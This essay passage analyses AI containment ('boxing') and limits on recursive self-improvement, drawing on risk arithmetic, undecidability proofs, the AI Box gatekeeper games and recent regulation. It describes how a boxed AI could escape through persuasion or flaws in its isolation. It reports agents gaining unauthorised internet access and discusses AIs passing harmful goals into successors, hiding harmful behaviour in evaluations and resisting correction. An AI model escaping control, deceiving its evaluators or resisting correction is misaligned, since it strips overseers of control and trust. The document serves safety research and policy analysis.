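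0.51 × 0.55 × 0.905 ≈ 0.25.

They made these estimates with little effort and warn that many could be wrong by orders of magnitude, so the 25% means very little as a forecast. But the same arithmetic shows how a stricter box could lower or raise the risk. If a stricter box raised the chance of failing to give the AI safe goals from 55% to 80% but cut the chance of containment failing from 51% to 30%, the total chance of catastrophe would fall from 25% to about 22%. If it cut the chance of containment failing only to 40%, the total would rise to about 29%.

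Baum and colleagues suggest avoiding this trade-off by putting a large record of human decisions and ethical reflection inside the box, so that the system can learn about human values without contact with people. This is almost the opposite of Chalmers's advice to tell the system as little about us as possible. Who is right depends on whether a system that knows people well is more likely to use that knowledge to help them or to manipulate them. A developer would have to decide what to put in the box before finding out.

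## Does growth inside the box make the box less reliable?

Developers can only test a box on systems that already exist. If the system inside then improves itself, it may become more capable than any they tested the box with, and even a correct test result doesn't show that the box will still hold.

A test goes out of date sooner when AI improves faster. Suppose a successful test stays valid for one year of AI progress at today's pace. At the tenfold pace reached by the end of the 17-month example, it would stay valid for about five weeks. A thorough examination of a new system could easily take longer than that.

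The operators could not learn much from an early period without failures either. Suppose, for illustration, that a box has a 0.1% chance of failing each month at first, and that this chance doubles every three months along with the system's ability. The box would have about a 4% chance of failing in the first year, but a 55% chance of failing within two years. If the monthly chance stayed at 0.1%, the two-year figure would be 2.4%. The difference comes entirely from the assumption that risk rises in step with ability, which may be true of only some parts of a box.

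### A prisoner who thinks faster

*The Coming Technological Singularity* (Vinge, 1993) gives the classic argument that a box can't hold a mind that thinks much faster than its keepers. Vinge, a mathematician and science-fiction writer, was answering the engineer Eric Drexler, who thought people could confine superhuman machines and safely use their results. Vinge asked readers to imagine being locked in their own house, with only a limited data connection to masters who think a million times more slowly. He had little doubt that the prisoner could, within a few years of the prisoner's own time, come up with "helpful advice" that would also set the prisoner free.

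| Time for the jailers | Time for the prisoner |
|---|---|
| 1 second | 11.6 days |
| 1 minute | 1.9 years |
| 1 hour | 114 years |
| 1 day | 2,738 years |

Ten years of the prisoner's thinking would pass in a little over five minutes for the jailers. If the jailers took two days off, the prisoner would have nearly 5,500 years to plan what to write next.

However, the ratio gives the prisoner more time to think without giving them more conversation. If the jailers take a minute to read each message and reply, the prisoner waits almost two years for every answer. The prisoner could spend those years planning the next message, but might still know very little about the people reading it. A language model trained on internet text would know more about people like them.

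A million is also an extreme ratio. Forethought's simulation starts with systems that think 30 times as fast as people, so they do a month of thinking in a day. Getting from 30 to a million would take about 15 doublings, or between five and six years if speed doubled every 4.5 months, as training efficiency now does. It would probably take longer, because more efficient software helps more with running many copies than with making one copy think faster. The operators could also slow the machines down, as Chalmers suggested.

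Vinge distinguished between thinking faster and thinking more deeply. He doubted that a dog's mind, sped up to experience a thousand years of life, would reach any human insight. He called fast thinking at a human level "weak superhumanity" and expected a deeper mind to be profoundly different, though he found it hard to say how. His prisoner, who only thinks faster, is therefore the milder case. The example still gives good reason to think that an unchanged text connection would become less safe as the system using it sped up, provided the jailers wanted its advice and acted on it.

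### No program can check every other program

If a computer could check everything the system was about to do, the people guarding the box would not have to rely on their own slow judgement. *Superintelligence cannot be contained* (Alfonseca, Cebrian and colleagues, 2016) proves that no checker can do this for every program. The paper calls a system containable if some control strategy stops it from acting whenever it would harm people and lets it act otherwise. Such a strategy needs a procedure that takes any program and its input, always finishes, and correctly reports whether running the program would cause harm.

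Their proof relies on the halting problem, the problem of deciding whether a program will eventually stop or run forever. Alan Turing proved in 1936 that no program can solve it in every case. Suppose that a program D could. We could then write a program G that takes another program's code, uses D to check whether that program would stop when given its own code, and does the opposite, running forever if D's result is "stops" and stopping if it is "runs forever". When G is given its own code, D's result about G is wrong either way, so D can't exist.

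Alfonseca and colleagues then argue as follows:

1. Suppose a checker could tell whether any program would cause harm.
2. Take any program T. Write a new program that first runs T in isolation and then, if T finishes, does something harmful.
3. The new program causes harm if T stops, and only if T stops.
4. The checker's verdict on the new program would therefore reveal whether T ever stops.
5. No program can work that out for every T, so the checker can't exist.

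*No finite rulebook can certify every safe program* (Pérez-Acle, 2026) describes a program that searches the even numbers above 2 for one that is not the sum of two primes, and opens a safe if it finds one. The program is harmless if Goldbach's conjecture is true, but nobody has proved or disproved the conjecture. Pérez-Acle ran the program for a million steps, which covered every even number up to about two million, and the safe stayed closed, though a later number could still open it. Watching a program can prove that it breaks a rule such as "never open the safe", but for some programs no amount of watching can prove that they never will.

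The Goldbach program is very simple, and the proof does not depend on intelligence. The theorem applies equally to a box on its first day and after years of self-improvement, so it is not evidence that growth makes a box less reliable.

Alfonseca and colleagues argue that a superintelligence would be harder to judge than a simple program. They compare it with busy beavers, tiny programs that write as many symbols as possible before stopping. When they wrote, there were about 40 programs with only five internal states that nobody had proved would run forever. In 2024, an online collaboration called the Busy Beaver Challenge settled every five-state case with a machine-checked proof. People had found methods that worked for all of these programs, even though no method works for every program. Yampolskiy, who thinks boxes are unlikely to hold powerful AI, likewise notes that the theorem is only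 about arbitrary programs.

### Proving things about the box instead

Engineers already prove things about particular programs. *Machine-Generated Code Deserves Machine-Checked Proofs* (2026) describes one early success, CompCert, a C compiler with a machine-checked proof that it works correctly. Such proofs have usually been too expensive for ordinary software. In *Prediction*, Kleppmann (2025) expects AI to make them far cheaper, because a small, reliable proof checker can reject any invalid proof an AI writes and make the AI try again.

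Alfonseca and colleagues object that verification works only for restricted kinds of programs and inputs, whereas a superintelligence would take in the state of the world. They are probably right about the system inside the box. Nobody has a precise definition of harm, let alone a way to prove that a system with billions of weights will never cause any, and each round of self-improvement would require a new proof.

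The box itself is a much better subject for a proof. Its software is ordinary code with a narrow job, such as passing on only approved messages, and it stays the same while the system inside changes. A proof could therefore cover every program that might run in the box, including ones that don't exist yet. It would not cover a faulty chip or an operator's mistake.

*Machines that halt resolve the undecidability of artificial intelligence alignment* (Melo, Máximo and colleagues, 2025) also proposes making the AI easier to check, by building it from parts with proven properties and forcing every run to finish within a set number of steps. The halting problem would then no longer be an obstacle, because a checker could in theory try every possible input. But an input of only 300 bits has about 10⁹⁰ possible values, more than the number of atoms in the observable universe, so the checker would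 need a shortcut.

Pérez-Acle proves a related limit for machines with fixed memory. A checker that is never wrong about any program on such a machine needs roughly as much memory as the programs it judges. A sealed box's memory is fixed, so this requirement would not grow as the system's software improved.

### Restricting without predicting

A box can restrict a program without anyone having to predict what the program will do. A computer with no network connection can't send an email, whatever program it is running.

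The second step of the proof by Alfonseca and colleagues even depends on the assumption that T can't hurt anyone while it runs, because it is isolated from the outside world. Their definition of containment requires blocking every harmful action and no harmless ones, and they proved that no general procedure can do this. Complete isolation doesn't meet the definition because it blocks harmless actions too.

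A more cautious control can block harmless programs. Pérez-Acle gives the example of eBPF, a part of the Linux operating system that accepts extension programs only if it can prove them safe. Such a control will always reject some safe programs. Panigrahy and Sharan (2025), in *Limitations on Accurate, Trusted, Human-level Reasoning*, proved that a checker that is never wrong and that people trust must answer "don't know" about some programs that those people can prove well-behaved. This does not endanger a box if "don't know" means "don't run", but it makes the system inside less useful.

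Pérez-Acle generated 2.2 million random programs, and 1.6% of them were unsafe. Among the programs whose behaviour Pérez-Acle could establish, a quick check that ran each one for 128 steps caught every unsafe one. But seven quick checkers failed on every program written to defeat a particular checker, and only a checker that ran the program for the full time limit was always right.

A boxed system with harmless aims would probably write programs more like the random ones. A system with harmful aims might write the other kind, and would get better at it as it improved. Alfonseca and colleagues acknowledge that people run billions of unproven programs every day without disaster, but they are unsure whether the same confidence would be justified for a superintelligence.

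Operators can avoid some of this problem by letting a program run and blocking a forbidden action just before it happens. This works only if a machine can recognise the action. A machine can easily detect an attempt to send data over a network, but it can't easily tell whether advice is harmful. Melo and colleagues suggest a filter that replaces any output a judging program rejects with an approved one, but they admit that writing the judging program is the main difficulty. So a box is likely to stay more reliable if its rules depend on easily checked facts, such as the length of a message, rather than on what the message would lead people to do.

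### The person at the terminal

Some boxes also rely on a person to refuse to let the AI out. In 2002, Yudkowsky played a boxed AI in two text conversations of at least two hours, each with a gatekeeper who would receive $10 or $20 for keeping the AI in. Both gatekeepers let the AI out. Yudkowsky later played three games for higher stakes, winning one and losing two. The players agreed to keep the conversations secret, so nobody else knows what persuaded the gatekeepers.

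The games are evidence that someone could talk a determined gatekeeper into letting the AI out, but they are very poor evidence of how often this would happen. Even if the gatekeepers had been a random sample of people, three wins in five games would be consistent with a success rate from about 15% to 95%. Yudkowsky calls the results "strictly anecdotal evidence."

The rules Yudkowsky wrote after the first two games also differ from how a sensible company would run a box. In the game, the gatekeeper has to keep talking, can't consult friends, and has sole power to release the AI. A company could require several people to agree, which Yudkowsky suggests as a variation for future games. But a real box could also be harder to guard than the game, because a superintelligence might be far more persuasive than a human player and could offer real benefits, which the rules forbid.

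Later players have had mixed results. In *I attempted the AI Box Experiment again! (And won—Twice!)*, Tuxedage reports a win as the AI. In *i played as ai in ai box and it was generally frustrating*, the AI player did not get out but, within the game, gained access to the databases of 500 hospitals and got nanobots released into the atmosphere. Yudkowsky's rules would count that as a win for the gatekeeper, although a real box would have failed long before the nanobots were released.

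### What a better system gains from the same box

Physical separation is probably the part of a box that growth weakens least. No system can use a cable that isn't there, however intelligent it is. The builders could have left flaws in the separation, and a better system would be more likely to find them, but its intelligence doesn't create more of them. If there is a 5% chance that the builders left any flaw a system could use, the risk from such flaws rises towards 5% as the system improves but never exceeds it. In the illustration with the doubling risk, by contrast, failure eventually becomes almost certain.

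That 5% could easily be too low. Chan and colleagues report that in 2026, OpenAI agents meant to work in isolation from one another got unauthorised internet access. Those agents were not improving themselves, so isolation can fail without any growth inside the box. Chan and colleagues still think policymakers should consider requiring isolated environments, such as networks with no outside connection, for some tests and uses of AI systems that do AI research.

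The system's influence on people depends on the channel its operators give it. If it can only answer yes or no, it has two possible messages, however intelligent it becomes. If Vinge's prisoner received one yes-or-no question an hour, they would have 114 years to consider each answer, but still only two answers to choose from. But if the system can reply in 1,000 characters, it has about 10³⁰¹ possible replies even at one bit per character, a rough figure for ordinary English, and a more capable system could keep finding more persuasive ones.

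As a system grows, its influence therefore increases much less through a narrow channel than through a wide one, although short answers add up. Answers to twenty yes-or-no questions a day total 7,300 bits in a year, as much as about seven of those longer replies. But the people outside would choose the questions, and they could compare the answers with what they already knew.

Operators may find it hard to keep the channel narrow, however. This is a practical version of Chalmers's dilemma, and it gets worse as the system improves and has more to offer. Operators who were content with yes-or-no answers from a mediocre system might want full explanations from a brilliant one. If they widened the channel, they would need to retest the box with the improved system, since the original test would have covered neither the wider channel nor the improved system.

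## Can self-improvement itself be limited?

Narrowing a box's channels limits what the system inside can do to people, but the system can still become more capable. To stop or slow that, the operators would need takeoff limits. Ord lists possible restrictions: careful monitoring, meaningful human control, speed limits on how much capability may rise in a month, enforced pauses at certain levels of capability, and bans on some approaches to recursive self-improvement. A government could write these into law, or a company could adopt them as policy.

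### Where each limit acts

To complete a round of self-improvement, an AI system has to find a better method, test it, train or edit the next version, and put that version to work. Different limits on takeoff affect different steps.

| Takeoff limit | What it restricts | What it leaves free | What somebody has to check |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cap on compute | Experiments and training runs | Finding methods that need less compute | How much compute the system uses, and for what |
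| No access to its own weights and training code | Editing or retraining itself | Improving its scaffold | Who and what can open the files |
| Human approval for each generation | Starting the next training run | Research between approvals | Whether the people approving understand the plan |
| Ceiling on capability gained per month | The speed of the whole loop | Steady improvement below the ceiling | Capability, measured the same way every month |
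| Pause at set thresholds | Going beyond a given level | Everything the system can already do | Whether it has reached the threshold |

A cap on compute limits capability less as the software improves. If training efficiency keeps doubling every 4.5 months, after a year the same cap allows a model that would have needed about six times as much compute at the start. The operators would have to keep lowering the cap to keep capability from rising.

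Anyone limiting an AI system's compute would also need to know how the system uses it. *Bare Minimum Mitigations for Autonomous AI Development* (Clymer, Duan and colleagues, 2025) sets out recommendations from a workshop of 20 experts. One is that developers should be able to detect AI agents using large amounts of compute in ways nobody intended, for instance to start an unauthorised training run.

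A model can work without access to the files that hold its own weights, so operators can lock those files. They would have to lock the scaffold too, because the Darwin Gödel Machine's agents improved a lot by changing only their scaffold. A system with spare machines could also write new training code and train a different model from scratch, so these locks work much better together with a cap on compute.

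In 2024, an international group of scientists called for a rule that no AI system should improve itself without explicit human approval and assistance. But Clymer and colleagues point out that the criteria for meaningful approval remain unclear. They want developers to understand and document how they train and test their systems. They would let AI systems judge the safety evidence only if there were compelling reasons to trust them.

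*Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) proposes checking whether staff have this understanding. But they might cram for the audit, or use AI tools to answer questions without understanding the answers. The paper recommends audits without blame or retaliation, which should give people less reason to hide what they don't know.

Requiring approval slows self-improvement even if the answer is always yes. If a round of improvement takes people 90 days and an AI two days, the AI is 45 times as fast. If each round also has to wait two weeks for approval, the totals are 104 and 16 days, and the AI is only 6.5 times as fast.

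*AI Governance Should Prioritize Control and Knowledge Boundaries Over Limiting Intelligence* (Luuk, 2026) reports a similar effect in a simulation where agents searched for useful discoveries and more intelligent agents were better at picking which idea to test next. In a digital setting with quick tests, a superintelligent agent finished 8.6 times as fast as an ordinary one. When ten of the steps needed slow authorisation, its advantage fell to 2.8 times. The superintelligent agent wasted little time on bad ideas, so waiting took up a larger share of its total time than of the ordinary agent's. The simulation is far simpler than real AI research, but the effect would apply to any process with a fixed delay in every round.

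A ceiling on monthly gains needs a good measure of capability, because a system could stay below the ceiling on every test and still improve quickly at something nobody had tested. One alternative is to limit risk directly. The AI Futures Project's *How to pace the US frontier*, published in August 2026, gives the example of limiting each company to a 1% risk of existential catastrophe per month, as judged by outside assessors. A company at that limit would still run a risk of about 11% over a year, and nobody knows how to measure such risks accurately.

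Another of its options would require companies to do AI research with older models, for example ones from nine months earlier. This would slow the feedback loop directly, because a better model could not help build its successor for nine months. It would also be easier to check than a percentage risk, since an inspector would only have to find out which model was doing the research.

*Technology Speed Limits* (2026) makes an economic case for speed limits that adapt as people learn how dangerous a technology is. Going slowly now keeps open the option of stopping later, which would be worth much less if the dangerous system already existed.

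### What would the extra time buy?

Slowing down makes AI safer only if people use the time well. *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines* (Gan, 2026) models a company whose AI goes from automating software engineering to outperforming top experts at virtually everything. At full speed, this takes 18 months and carries a 75% chance of humans irreversibly losing control. Both numbers are judgements by the AI Futures Project, not measurements.

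In the model, each month with a capable AI in the world carries some risk, and so does each step to a stronger AI. Slowing down adds months without removing any steps, so if safety research achieves nothing, delay increases the danger. A rule that limits research compute and stretches the 18 months to 30 then raises the chance of catastrophe by about 5 percentage points. Making the company use older models for research raises it by about 17 points, because most of that delay comes near the end, when the models are most dangerous.

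The risk is much lower if safety research works. In Gan's main example, the company puts all its compute into safety research for a year, then follows its original development schedule a year late. By then its compute has quadrupled, so the schedule takes an eighth of it instead of half, and the company can put the rest into more safety research. The chance of catastrophe falls to 8%, even if safety research is only 69% as productive as the scenario assumes. If it is less than 57% as productive, no rule can keep the monthly risk below the chosen ceiling without delaying development by more than a year.

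A box with fixed hardware would lose part of this benefit, because its compute would not grow during the pause. In the model, if nobody learns anything during a pause on fixed compute, the pause only prolongs the risk from the existing system. The operators could avoid that risk by switching the system off, but they would have to do their safety research without it.

### Developers want AI to improve AI

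The main practical obstacle to takeoff limits is that AI companies are trying to start the self-improvement those limits would restrict. *Internal Deployment Gaps in AI Regulation* (Kwon and Casper, 2026) describes how companies use their best systems themselves. An internal system may be able to read the company's private code, edit experimental code and launch training runs. For research, companies often use "helpful-only" versions, which comply with any request. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, set a goal of having a "true automated AI researcher" by March 2028. Such a researcher would be little use to the company without compute, code or permission to run experiments.

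This work mostly happens out of public view. *AI Behind Closed Doors* (2025) points out that companies will use their most advanced systems internally first. A model could therefore help train its successor, and that successor another, before customers saw any of them. When a company releases a product, users and outside researchers soon find some of its faults. Kwon and Casper note that internal use brings no such scrutiny, so regulators learn only what the company chooses or has to disclose.

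Internal systems also change more continuously than products. A company can retrain one on its own code in February, give it new tools in March and connect it to other systems in April, all without a release date. This makes it hard to decide when an inspection or a new approval is due.

### What the law requires

California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act explicitly cover internal use by large frontier AI developers. SB 53 has been in force since January 2026, and the RAISE Act takes effect in January 2027. The table summarises the two laws as Kwon and Casper describe them.

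| | SB 53 | RAISE Act |
|---|---|---|
| Publish how the company assesses catastrophic risks from internal use | Yes | Yes |
| Review those assessments before using a model extensively inside the company | Yes | Yes |
| Send regulators confidential summaries of internal risks | Every quarter | Every quarter |
| Report critical safety incidents | Within 15 days | Within 72 hours |
| Register with the state | No | Yes, renewed every two years |
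| Protect whistleblowers | Yes | No |
| Define "extensive" internal use | No | No |
| Provide for independent checks of the company's summaries | No | No |

Both laws require companies to assess and report risks, but neither caps capability gains or requires outside permission before an AI system trains its successor. Under both laws, companies must publish detailed reports before releasing a model, but not for a model they keep inside the company.

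Quarterly summaries could also arrive too late. If a company's software doubled in quality every two weeks, it would improve at least 64-fold between summaries. Each company also decides which changes to a model are big enough to disclose, so many small changes could add up to a large one without the company disclosing any of them.

The European Union's AI Act covers systems that a company puts into service "for own use", which Kwon and Casper think probably includes internal AI research. The Act exempts systems built solely for scientific research, but Kwon and Casper argue that using AI to speed up commercial model development should not qualify. Companies must give regulators their most detailed reports only for models they place on the market.

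LawAI's *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting—If We’re Lucky* notes that OpenAI told European regulators that its agents had gained unauthorised internet access in July 2026. By contrast, recent assessments suggest that American state laws may be poorly suited to such cases. Incident reports are useful, but they reach regulators only after something has gone wrong.

### Inspectors and powers to pause

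Chan and colleagues want governments to start by finding out what is happening inside AI companies. They suggest that companies report how much of their research AI does, how quickly their algorithms improve, and how they divide spending between people, experiments and AI systems that do research. Independent evaluators could test systems before companies use them internally, or inspectors could work inside the companies, as they do at American nuclear power plants.

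Chan and colleagues also suggest ways to slow the process down. Governments could limit how much capabilities may rise in a given period, or make further development conditional on adequate safety measures. They could also require isolated environments and work with data centre operators on ways to pause particular AI research workloads. Such a pause would be much less disruptive than cutting power to a whole data centre, because hospitals and businesses could keep using the models they already had. Chan and colleagues stress that governments must prepare these measures in advance, since an intelligence explosion would move faster than normal policymaking.

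In *Policy on the AI Exponential*, Amodei, who runs Anthropic, proposes rules more like those for aviation safety. Qualified outsiders would test powerful models for four kinds of risk, including automated research that could speed up the other three, and the government could block the deployment of a model if the risk were unacceptable. If "deployment" meant only public release, a company could still use the blocked model to build the next one, so the rule would need to cover internal use to limit self-improvement.

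Kwon and Casper suggest basing legal duties on what a system does, such as whether it does work the company relies on, instead of on whether the company calls it research. But regulators would have to trust the company's description of that work. A threshold based on how much compute a model had used would be easier to verify, although it might cover harmless systems and miss dangerous ones.

### Arguments against limits

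Limiting self-improvement can delay its benefits. If an intelligence explosion could bring medical cures years sooner, preventing it would mean some patients die waiting. In Gan's main example, customers lose all the value of AI services over the first two years and 13% over five. Stronger evidence that safety research works would allow a shorter delay and reduce the five-year loss to about 4%. Whether the delay is worthwhile depends mainly on how likely a permanent loss of control is, since that could forfeit the later benefits too.

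Competition is a harder problem. The AI Futures Project estimates that the leading country is four to eight months ahead of its nearest rival, and that the rival would need about a year to catch up if the leader stopped. *Radical Optionality* warns that overly strict rules could drive development to places with less oversight. One company limiting itself might therefore achieve little beyond letting a less careful company go first.

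This objection is much weaker against limits that bind all the main competitors. According to the think tank IFP, over 1,300 employees of frontier AI companies called in July 2026 for the US government to build the capacity to pace automated AI research through international coordination. OpenAI's *A blueprint for a federal framework* states that no single lab or company should decide the pace of AI. The AI Futures Project's *AI 2040* recommends, rather than predicts, a future in which the United States and China delay superintelligence from 2030 to 2040.

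Governments may also be more willing to act than they seem. Cunningham and colleagues think political and social barriers could stop an acceleration that was technically possible. They point to the Trump administration's reaction to Anthropic's Mythos model after a period of little interest in regulation.

An international agreement would need verification. Counting chips would not reveal a better algorithm, and Gan notes that safety research is hard to tell from research that makes AI more capable. *AI 2040* proposes a radical solution, which *Total research transparency would be nice* summarises as roughly letting everyone see anything that one AI researcher can see. This would make secret progress harder at the laboratories that took part. But it would also give a country that later broke the agreement all of its rivals' latest methods, and it would do nothing about a laboratory nobody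 knew existed.

Governments could misuse a power to pause research. Chan and colleagues give the example of a government slowing every company except its favourite. Amodei would restrict the power to the four tested risks and add protections against political favouritism and arbitrary decisions. These protections would help, but a government determined to favour one company might still find a technical excuse. A power to pause every company at the same published threshold would be harder to abuse than a power to choose which companies to stop.

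Luuk argues that limiting intelligence is the wrong approach. If takeoff is fast, operators can't reduce a running system's intelligence as quickly as it rises. If takeoff is slow, they have time to restrict what the system can do and know instead, so limiting its intelligence is less necessary. The first point is a good reason to set takeoff limits before improvement begins, but it doesn't show that those limits would fail. The second depends largely on physical experiments and official approvals slowing the AI down. Luuk accepts that purely digital work can avoid these delays, and AI research is mostly digital. Luuk answers that control over important actions then matters even more, but that is a reason to use a box together with takeoff limits.

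### Why safe goals still matter

Luuk also considers the possibility that every complex system has a flaw a superintelligence would find. Giving the AI safe goals would then be the only safeguard left. Luuk doubts this, but safe goals would be valuable even with a good box. In Barrett and Baum's fault tree, the catastrophe can happen only if containment and safe goals both fail. A box also protects people only while they keep the system inside and treat its answers with care. If they eventually let it run factories or advise governments, its goals will affect them directly.

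Even a goal that sounds harmless could be dangerous. Barrett and Baum repeat the example of an AI whose only goal is to play chess well, and which takes the world's resources to play better. If people tested such a system while it was weak, they might find only a strong interest in chess.

Self-improvement adds another difficulty, because safe goals have to survive every round. A Gödel machine evaluates each rewrite against its current goal, so it would normally keep that goal. This stability is useful if the goal is right, but it would also preserve a mistaken goal. The behaviour of today's language models depends on their training rather than on a goal written in code, so a newly trained successor could end up with slightly different goals from the model that designed it.

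This could happen by accident if the old model wrote misleading training examples or gave high marks to the wrong behaviour. It could also happen on purpose. Clymer and colleagues warn that AI agents with harmful goals could pass them on through the training data they write, or fail to report harmful behaviour in the models they evaluate. The next generation might then do the same when it helps train its successor.

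Small risks add up over many rounds of self-improvement. Suppose each round has a 99% chance of preserving the system's goals. If the errors are independent and nobody corrects them, the chance that the goals survive intact is about 61% after 50 rounds and 37% after 100.

Barrett and Baum describe two main approaches. Some researchers want to prove mathematically, before the system starts, that its goals are safe and will stay the same. A proof could greatly increase confidence, but it would delay the launch and still could not guarantee safety, because people might have chosen the wrong goal. Others would train the system as it grows, rewarding good behaviour somewhat as parents do with children. This would require a slow takeoff, because people would not have time to teach a system that became superintelligent over a weekend.

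Limiting takeoff could therefore help make the system's goals safe as well as limit its capability. A pause after each generation would give people time to compare the new system's behaviour with the old one's and correct any change before the next round. This would work only if the system accepted correction, which a system that cared about its present goals would have a reason to resist. Its designers would need to make it keep good goals but let people change bad ones, and nobody yet knows how to guarantee both.
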